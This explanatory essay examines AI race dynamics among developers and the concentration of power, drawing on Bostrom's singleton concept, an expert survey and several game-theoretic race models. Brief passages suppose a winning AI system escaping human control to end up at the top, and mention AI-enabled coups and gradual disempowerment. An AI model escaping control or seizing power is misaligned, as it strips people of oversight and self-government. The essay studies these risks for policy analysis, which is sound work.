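# Race dynamics among AI developers and the concentration of power

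## What makes a competition a race, and what makes power concentrated

An AI race is a competition to be the first to build AI systems of some very high capability, in which the first to succeed gains something that later developers do not. The competitors may be companies, governments, or companies backed by governments. Power becomes concentrated when control over other people and resources shifts lastingly to a few holders who face few checks. Competition among AI developers does not necessarily lead to concentrated power, although writers on AI policy often combine the two by claiming that somebody will win the race and that the winner will hold enormous power. Companies can compete hard for years in a field where being first brings no special advantage, and a company or state can lose a technical lead before using it to gain control over anyone.

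A frontier developer is a company or project that trains AI models among the most capable in existence. In December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose Google DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, also train large models. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but these trail the leading American models by some months. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces a summer 2025 safety index of these seven companies, none of which scored above a D for its preparations to control systems that match or exceed human abilities.

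### The parts of a race

A race needs rivals, a finish line and a prize for reaching it first. It becomes dangerous to people outside it when competitors can go faster by taking less care.

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a race dynamic as a situation in which one project fears being overtaken by another. A project with no competitors can therefore be in a race if it does not know that it is alone. Bostrom's example is the atomic bomb, which the Allies would probably have built more slowly if they had not wrongly believed that Germany might be close to having one. Developers' beliefs about each other are therefore evidence of a race even when those beliefs are mistaken.

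The historical evidence on the value of finishing first is mixed. Bostrom compared six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important, and estimated how far the second country lagged behind the first. The lag was about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellite launch, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. In none of the six did the leader turn its head start into permanent dominance. Espionage, public information and the knowledge that the technology was possible all helped the second country catch up. If AI resembles these cases, the advantage of finishing first will last only months or years. The argument that AI is different depends on how quickly a lead might grow, which Bostrom tries to capture with the concept of a decisive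 strategic advantage, explained below.

The finish line in AI is less clear than in most races. Two common candidates are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence, which would go far beyond that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. It also cites people who think AGI has already arrived. This disagreement makes AGI a poor finish line, but a developer who thinks it is close has a reason to hurry even if they are wrong.

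Making an AI system safe can delay it or slow it down, and in a close race either may hand the lead to a less careful developer. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom imagines one system that needs six more months of safety work after everything else is finished, and another that runs a hundred times slower in its safe form than in its unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could accept both the delay and the slowdown and stay ahead. The trade-off between safety and speed is older than AI. *Information Hazards in AI Races* recounts that during the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay so that the team could do more calculations and tests.

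In the worst case that Bostrom's book considers, every team in a race spends nothing on safety. *Superintelligence 28*, a commentary on the book, objects that winning would be worth nothing to a team that neglected safety entirely, so such a team would often prefer a smaller chance of winning with a better outcome. On that view, racing reduces safety below what anyone would want, but not to zero. Mathematical models of AI races make this disagreement precise, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions.

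Everyday language uses "race" for several kinds of competition that work differently.

| Kind of competition | What the rivals are after | Is there a finish line? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent race | A legal monopoly for whoever files first | Yes, the filing | Two drug companies working on the same molecule |
| Arms race | Strength compared with the rival's | No, each gain prompts a reply | Drivers who buy heavier cars because other drivers have them |
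| Ordinary market competition | Customers, whom several sellers can share | No | Two bakeries on one street |
| Race to the bottom | Lower costs or more speed, at the expense of standards | No, except the point where nothing is left to cut | Haulage firms that let drivers skip rest breaks because competitors do |

AI developers can be in more than one of these kinds of competition at once. Selling subscriptions is ordinary market competition, and several companies can make money at it. Two governments that each want military AI no worse than the other's are in an arms race, which could continue indefinitely without a winner. Either contest can become a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their safety standards in turn because each fears falling behind. Only the belief that reaching some level of AI first would decide the contest permanently makes it resemble a patent race, in which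 the first to file gets a monopoly.

Race framing means describing AI development as a race and drawing conclusions about policy or strategy from that description. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how American politicians use the arms-race label to oppose regulation at home, arguing that rules would handicap the United States against China. Senator Ted Cruz made this kind of argument in 2025 when he announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race". Politicians can gain from calling AI development a race whether or not it is one, so frequent use of the word is weak evidence that a race exists.

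### Concentrated power

The phrase "concentration of power" can describe either a dictatorship or a firm with most of the sales in its market, and people arguing about AI easily shift from one meaning to the other. One can tell them apart by asking who holds the power, what it is power over, and how easily others could take it back.

The holder of concentrated power may be a person, a company, a state or an AI system. One person might gain control of a state through an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power using advanced AI in place of human supporters. Whether an AI system can hold power is contested. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats certain AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. It points out that such systems screen job applicants, determine loan approvals and select what people read, with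 little human involvement. This claim is about how the systems function, so it does not depend on whether AI is conscious or deserves legal personhood. A sceptic can answer that a bank chose its lending system and can switch it off, so the power is still the bank's. That answer holds as long as the bank could in practice do without the system. It becomes weaker if people slowly lose influence as AI systems replace them in the economy, the state and culture, a process researchers call gradual disempowerment.

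Power can also be over different things, such as markets, force, government or information. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use a similar list of five kinds: economic, physical, authoritative, epistemic and narrative. The last two cover roughly what people can know and which stories they hear. Having one kind of power can help an actor gain another, but does not guarantee it. A company may dominate the market for AI models and still have to obey a court, because the court can call on police and the company cannot. Anyone who claims that AI will concentrate power should therefore identify the step at which power over a market becomes power over a government, if the claim relies on one.

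The number of actors who control AI matters less than whether others can challenge them and reverse the harm they do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish either catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why elections, courts, competitors, the departure of staff or customers, and other means of correction would fail. The paper also warns against assuming that spreading AI widely is safe, since many holders of a dangerous capability may be harder to monitor than a few.

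### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

At the far end of the scale, a project has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This is a much higher standard than being the best or richest project.

Bostrom argues that whether a lead in AI could become decisive depends on how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence. If it takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. For a case in between, suppose the takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. The first nine months lead up to the crossover, after which the system itself drives most of its further improvement, and growth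 is much faster in the last three. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month twelve. The follower starts in month six and doesn't reach even the crossover until month fifteen, three months after the leader has finished. A six-month lead, which meant little in the space race, would here leave one project with a superintelligence while the other's system was still near human level.

This argument depends on the acceleration after the crossover. Without it, the follower would still be six months behind at the end and could copy the leader. *Counter Considerations on AI Arms Races* treats the claim that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage as a separate premise, which people who favour racing need to defend but often take for granted. Rendall and colleagues also report specific doubts about the military advantage. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures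 could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent attacker's methods, and others think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

Having such an advantage is different from using it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell, favoured launching or threatening a first strike to keep the monopoly. Others proposed giving it up in return for a strong international government that alone would hold nuclear weapons. Neither happened, and the monopoly ended when the Soviet Union built its own bomb.

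If either plan had worked, the result might have been a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful AI would qualify. A moral code could also qualify if it were universally followed and self-enforcing. A singleton may contain a great variety of people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does.

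Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom lists dangerous arms races first among them. But a bad singleton would have no other states outside it. When one state ruins itself today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and better-run countries offer a model for reform. None of these remedies would be available under a bad singleton, and surveillance and other security technology might make it permanently stable. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind, but called the question open. His historical argument, that human groups have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond, shows a trend towards larger units but gives little reason to expect that they will eventually merge into one.

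### How races and concentrated power affect each other

Racing may concentrate power simply because somebody wins. Rendall and colleagues say that a state with a decisive advantage in AI could replace the present order, in which no authority stands above states, with a hierarchy. They add that if the winning system escapes human control, the AI itself may end up at the top instead of any human competitor.

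Fear of concentrated power also drives racing. States face a security dilemma when a step that one takes for its own safety looks like a threat to the others, and they respond in kind. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world has a strong reason to stop a rival from winning, whether by racing or by attacking. Bostrom notes that a lagging state might strike at the leader in desperation, and that a leader who foresees this might strike first. The more power people believe the winner will gain, the more dangerous the contest becomes, even if winning would not bring that power.

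A policy can reduce the danger from racing while increasing the danger from concentrated power, or the reverse. Having fewer teams puts less pressure on each, and Bostrom suggests that risk would fall if teams joined into fewer coalitions. But if they all merged, the one remaining project would have no competitor to restrain it. Bostrom's later paper on openness examines the opposite policy, in which developers publish their code and ideas. He expects this to bring more rivals close to the front, which would make it harder for anyone to pause for safety but less likely that one developer monopolises the benefits.

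A merged project can answer to many people or to few, so merging projects does not always concentrate power to the same degree. Bostrom separates the chance of a singleton from the chance that a small group captures the future, since many people might jointly run a singleton. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and almost none of them had a say in what happened to the bomb. The military ran the project and answered to the US government, which, as Bostrom's book points out, was accountable to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. The number of people who work on a project, or of companies that join it, is therefore a poor measure of how concentrated the power over it is.

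### How AI experts rank the two dangers

The broadest recent evidence on how seriously specialists take these dangers comes from a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports three rounds held between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. Looking five years ahead, the experts divided 100 percentage points for each of 24 risks among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage of similar scale to things like democratic norms. The experts rated each risk twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as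 they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
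| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

These five risks have the highest severity scores, but the scores are so close that the order among them means little. The 95% intervals for catastrophe also overlap widely, at 12.0 to 21.6% for competitive dynamics and 12.1 to 24.8% for power centralisation. The two risks differ more in the second column of percentages, where mitigations cut the estimate for competitive dynamics by more than half and the estimate for power centralisation by much less. Competitive dynamics started lower, so its larger drop cannot be explained by a higher starting point, which Saeri and colleagues caution may partly account for larger drops. The experts seem to think that ordinary policy can do more about racing than about centralised power. One of them called power centralisation perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the organisations that develop AI are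 often the best placed to capture its benefits.

When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Competitive dynamics were not among the top five. Perhaps people see racing more as a cause of other harms than as a harm in itself.

The percentages are less reliable than the ranking. The participants are AI risk specialists without a forecasting record, some of them volunteered, and each rated severity only in areas where they claimed expertise, where they are likely to be most alarmed. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limitations. The power centralisation category also includes unfair distribution of benefits, so a respondent worried about inequality and one worried about dictatorship could give the same score for different reasons.

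### Four questions

To judge whether a particular competition is a race, and whether it leads to concentrated power, one needs answers to four questions.

1. **Does being first bring a lasting prize?** The evidence lies in how long leads last, how fast rivals copy, and whether a leader can stop them from catching up.
2. **Do developers speed up or cut safety work because of rivals?** The difficulty is in the "because". A company may hurry to please customers or investors, and would do so with no rival near it.
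3. **Would they slow down if others did, and could they tell?** Willingness is useless without some means of checking, and Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.
4. **Who gains power over whom?** A full answer names the holder, the people subject to the power, what it covers, and what they could still do to take it back.

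## Three mathematical models of an AI race

Mathematical models let researchers compare how careful an AI developer would be with and without rivals, which nobody can test by rerunning real AI development. The modeller writes down what each developer wants and what it can choose, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. The modeller can then remove a rival, or change what the rivals know, and compare the new equilibrium with the old one. In a model from 2013, teams decide once how careful to be, while in two models from autumn 2026, companies decide how fast to go.

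### Giving up safety to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

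A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 10, dropping every precaution adds 1 to a score that skill can move by 10. If µ is 0.1, the score depends almost entirely on how many precautions a team drops.

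Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues defend this odd assumption by pointing out that AI developers know their resources but not how hard the problem is. Under this assumption, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- **The gain.** Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s, and watching a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is ε × se/µ.
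- **The cost.** With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

s = µ/(en) when µ is below en, and s = 1 otherwise.

The risk of disaster is 1 − s. Extra rivals raise it because a team that will probably lose anyway has little to protect by being careful, yet gains as much from carelessness as it would with fewer rivals.

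If µ = 1.5 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of s = 0.75, so the risk is 25%. Five teams choose s = 0.3, which raises the risk to 70%. The teams themselves are also worse off. When there are two, each has an expected payoff of 0.375, compared with 0.5 if both were completely safe, but from full safety either team would gain by reducing its own safety. Safety falls to zero only if µ does, which supports the objection in *Superintelligence 28* to Bostrom's worst case.

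Next, let each team know its own capability x but nobody else's. Strong teams have more to lose from a careless win, so safety now rises with x. If it rises at the rate s′, a rival's score rises by only 1 − s′ for each unit of capability, and a team that shaves ε off its safety overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − s′) stronger than itself. Balancing gain against cost as before gives e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′), and the solution is

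s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

The most capable team always wins. With two teams and µ = 1.5, the winner's capability averages 1.0 and its safety averages half that, so the risk is 50%.

In the final case, every team knows everything. The best team still wins, but it must keep its safety level, s, low enough that the runner-up has no reason to overtake it. If the gap in capability between them is Δ, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake, and winning would then be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so teams take almost no precautions when they are closely matched, while a leader that is far ahead can take all of them.

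| Risk of disaster, µ = 1.5 | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Halving enmity increases safety in every column, though by different amounts. With no information, the formula gives s = 1.5, which is above the maximum, so both teams take every precaution. With full information, Δ/e doubles, and any gap above 0.5 now makes the leader completely safe, which happens in 44% of cases. When teams know only about themselves, safety rises only from x/2 to x/1.5, because the 1 in the denominator doesn't depend on enmity. The last two columns therefore change places. Knowing nothing is always safest in this model, but at low enmity it can be safer for teams to know about everyone than only about themselves.

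The effect of adding teams can also reverse. At e = 0.5, with each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 33% to 58% when µ is 1.5, but lowers it from 3.0% to 1.3% when µ is 5. When µ is 5, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

The model uses no data and omits much of real competition. Teams choose once, cannot respond to each other, cannot leave, and gain nothing from a rival's safety research. But it does show that careful people can end up in a dangerous race without anyone being irrational or malicious, if carelessness helps a team win and each team would rather win than lose.

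### Choosing a speed while safety catches up

Real developers watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change speed at any moment, anywhere between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). The paper appeared in September 2026, the same month that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms that care only about profit might do this without a government forcing them to.

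A safety threshold moves forward at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time, at a rate λ (the hazard), and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance.

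Start with the firms level with each other and with the threshold. If both move at speed g for ever, they are never in danger and their profits grow at g(α − β). With a discount rate of r, each unit of current profit is then worth

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race for ever, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard counts against them like extra interest. With a constant hazard, the value is

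1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

For illustration, let r = 0.05 a year, α − β = 0.04 and g = 0.5. Pacing is then worth 1/(0.05 − 0.02), or 33.3 years of current profit. With a hazard of 0.01, racing is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years, so the firms prefer to race. With a hazard of 0.03, it is worth 1/0.04, or 25 years, so they prefer to pace. The two options are worth the same at a hazard of 0.02. An endless race at any constant hazard eventually ends in disaster, after 100 years on average at 1% a year. A profit-maximising firm can accept this because it discounts distant losses and its profits grow faster in the meantime.

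Two firms that prefer to pace together will do so only if each also wants to do its part given what the other will do. Fudenberg and Koh therefore test two complete strategies.

Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level stay on the threshold. If one pulls ahead, the other races after it, so the breakaway firm faces the danger of a race but its lead doesn't grow. Breaking away is then worth no more than racing together, and pacing is an equilibrium when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

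Under the racing strategy, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. This is an equilibrium as long as λ is at most (1 − g)α. The danger depends on the more capable firm, so only a firm with a lead can reduce it by slowing down. If it slows, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α but escapes the hazard. Its rival races either way, so β does not affect the choice.

With α = 0.08 and β = 0.04, the two cut-offs are 0.02 and 0.04.

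| Hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.3 | 50 | Racing only |
| 3% | 33.3 | 25 | Both |
| 5% | 33.3 | 16.7 | Pacing only |

In the middle row, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to, and neither has assurance that the other won't. In the bottom row, a leader would slow down even if its rival never did. The paper also covers a hazard that rises with distance above the threshold. It converts this hazard into the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

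Faster safety research also favours pacing. It lowers both cut-offs because firms that can advance quickly without danger gain less by going faster still. But the pacing strategy does not always lead to a slow-down. With a 3% hazard and the numbers above, level firms that have already gone past the threshold will wait for safety to catch up only if that takes no more than about 6.4 years. Otherwise they do better to keep racing, so firms that delay pacing too long can lose the option.

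Both firms in this model know the hazard and where the threshold is. Real developers know neither, and a firm that believes the hazard is 1% will race against one that believes it is 5%. On the other hand, the model's firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

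A lab may hurry for reasons that would remain even if it had no rivals, such as impatience for revenue. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) tries to separate and measure these reasons. It covers a takeoff that starts with a system able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses top human experts in every field.

Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. A lab one year ahead of two rivals who are tied wins 55% of the time.

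| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
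| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule is the single research share that is best for the labs as a group. Labs that follow it accept another month of delay whenever it lowers the total hazard by more than 0.25 percentage points, their monthly discount rate. A racing lab accepts the delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 8.3 points.

Two things raise the threshold. Each of the three labs bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality, and this raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 points. The other 7.5 points come from competition, since a month's delay gives rivals a better chance at the prize. No lab's chance changes when they all slow down together.

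The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest depends on what is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the hazard from its own research, the chance falls to 33% even with the contest, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the contest's two shares, 91% and 39%, is about 65%.

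These shares also depend on how dangerous AI is. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the shares fall to 69% and 20%. On average they are 44%, so the contest is the smaller of the two causes.

A lab that adopts the common rule's research share by itself achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would bring if it bound every lab. Its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Racing labs also partly offset extra safety work. When every lab spends 25% of its computing power on safety, they raise their research share to 75%, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety but sets no speed limit, will not slow the race.

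In the model, open source slows the race if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs then work from one shared frontier, and none can get ahead. Each lab's research also advances everyone's AI, so each faces all of the hazard it adds. With both reasons for racing gone, the labs slow to the pace of the common rule. Bostrom expected openness to have the opposite effect, but he had less complete sharing in mind. Gan's result requires immediate and total publication, and the paper acknowledges that real releases come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals.

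The figures need more caution than the mechanisms. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and set the strength of the contest to produce that share, so the speed of the race is an input to the model. The 69 months is an output, but it depends on the assumption that labs earn nothing from customers along the way. That assumption is why the best common rule almost stops research, at 0.06%, a level that a lab with investors to pay could not sustain.

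The direction of the result is more robust. The common rule extends a takeoff that would last 36 months at full speed to 84 months. But if takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, or if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, labs do not choose the assumed 50% however strong the contest is. If safety knowledge did not accumulate at all, even the common rule would not slow anyone down, because delay would only add months of exposure.

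### What rivals know, and how many there are

The models reach different conclusions about information because each is about a different kind. In the 2013 model, ignorance is safest. Fudenberg and Koh find that openness about progress makes restraint easier, and in Gan's model complete publication removes the race.

Armstrong and colleagues consider what a team knows about its position before it makes its only choice. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners and no other way to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees a rival speed up can speed up too, and expecting that response discourages firms from cheating. In Gan's model, labs share the findings themselves, which removes the lead as well as the secrecy about it.

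Fudenberg and Koh model secrecy as a lag between a firm's internal progress and the moment its rival can see it. A cheating firm can use the lag to build a lead that it keeps after discovery. With the numbers used above, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 20 years at a 3% hazard, but only about 1.7 years at a 2.1% hazard, which is just above the point where pacing becomes possible. Below that point, even full transparency doesn't make pacing possible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that one way to shorten the lag is to have outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, work inside the companies.

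In practice, monitoring would reveal both whether anyone is cheating and how close the race is. It seems most likely to help developers who have already agreed on a pace, because they have an agreement to enforce. Without one, monitoring could lead two well-matched teams to conclude that being careful would lose them the race, as Armstrong and colleagues feared.

The results are more consistent on the number of rivals. In the 2013 model, extra teams usually add risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. In Gan's model, each extra lab also raises the threshold for delay, from 5.0 points for two labs to 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. That calculation holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given research share. If every new lab instead brings its own hazard, each may do a little less research, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations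 for one to five labs. Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, so their results do not address this question.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the industry has a fixed pool of resources and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources towards speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. The University of Chicago's public policy school explains that when there are few firms, extra resources may let them invest in safety as well as capability (UChicago Harris, 2026). Limiting computing power could therefore increase the danger in a concentrated industry.

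UChicago Harris is also more hopeful than Gan about one firm acting first, saying that competitors should slow down when a firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of the company's value, and by speeding up if it is small.

These results seem to favour mergers, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging. But none of the models includes any harm from power ending up in few hands. A rival's victory affects only the losing teams, and the public, if included at all, is harmed only by the disaster. The finding that fewer developers are safer therefore covers accidents, but not what a single remaining developer might do with its position.

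### Whether racing is in the racer's own interest

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) doubts that AI development is a race, if a race means that going fast is each side's best selfish choice. She begins with an ordinary arms race, which has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Building weapons costs 1, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built.

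Now suppose that building AI is certain to destroy everything. If anyone builds, everyone loses 10, and whoever builds also loses the 1 it spent. No sensible player would build, whether or not it had a rival. Grace's third game lies between these two, with a 50% chance of doom if anyone builds.

| Payoffs (you, rival) | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
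| You hold back | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player now wants to do whatever the other does. If the rival builds, building yields −6 and holding back yields −10. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 0 and building yields −1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others.

Varying the chance of doom while keeping Grace's other numbers gives three zones. Below 45%, each side should build regardless of what the other does. Between 45% and 90%, each should do what the other does. Above 90%, neither should build even if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh's three regions follow the same pattern, but are derived from profits, hazards and speeds.

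The boundaries of the zones depend on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. For a version in which building costs nothing, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) shows that mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from doom. Someone who considers doom nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer restraint when the chance of doom is above 10%, provided the other side holds back too. If they consider it ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. The formula does not include the harm from losing to a rival, so fear of the rival's victory cannot make restraint unstable between players who trust each other to hold back.

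A reader of that essay reasonably objected that a leader who expects to die of old age, and who thinks superintelligence might prevent it, could value winning very highly. The ratio that matters is the decision-maker's, which may differ a lot from the public's. Grace similarly wrote in TIME in 2023 that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the companies' investors and researchers may care a great deal.

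The fact that developers are visibly hurrying does not answer the objection. Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) compares them to champions playing furious chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The champions really are playing chess, but their strategy is a mistake. Developers may well fear being overtaken, but Grace asks whether acting on that fear is wise.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, appears to contradict Grace. The paper, which first came out in December 2025, describes a "suicide region" in which rational players deploy AGI although they expect to lose by it. Let AGI be worth V, cost I to deploy, and turn out safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each side loses D. The follower gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

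Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term (1 − π)D is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), no matter how large D is.

For example, let S = 0, I = 10, π = 0.5 and D = 100. Leading beats following when V is above 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 120. At V = 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so each would rather lead. If D were 1,000, the expected losses would be 480 and 500, and each would still rather lead. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region without deterring anyone from trying to lead.

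However, Tan calculates the follower's payoff on the assumption that the rival deploys. If neither side deploys, both get 0, which is better than losing 30. Tan acknowledges this and treats the opponent's acceleration as the default once a race has begun. Tan contrasts this with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study the choice before a race starts and find that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's result therefore corresponds to the column of Grace's table in which the rival builds, where Grace also finds that building is better.

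The cancellation also removes only the size of the catastrophe from the comparison, while the chance of safe success, π, remains. To justify leading, the prize has to be worth more than 20 at π = 0.5, more than 200 at π = 0.05, and more than 1,000 at π = 0.01. A player who is nearly certain of losing control bears the cost of deployment but will almost never get the prize. Grace's claim about near-certain doom therefore holds even under Tan's assumptions, unless the prize is enormous or the deployment cost is close to zero.

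The catastrophe term also cancels only if holding back leaves the danger unchanged. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's pause gives safety research time to catch up, so a greater hazard does restrain the firms. In an example from Grace, each side's safety work protects the other side half as much as itself. The rival is racing at full speed, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and putting everything into safety cuts a side's own chance of winning from 50% to zero. Doing so is still the best selfish choice, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely.

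Grace's objection is therefore strong against the claim that restraint can never be stable, but weaker as advice to a single developer whose rivals will certainly keep racing. Grace accepts that holding back may make no sense against an opponent known to be racing by mistake, and recommends talking to the opponent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms face the same problem when the market is above its critical size. All of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

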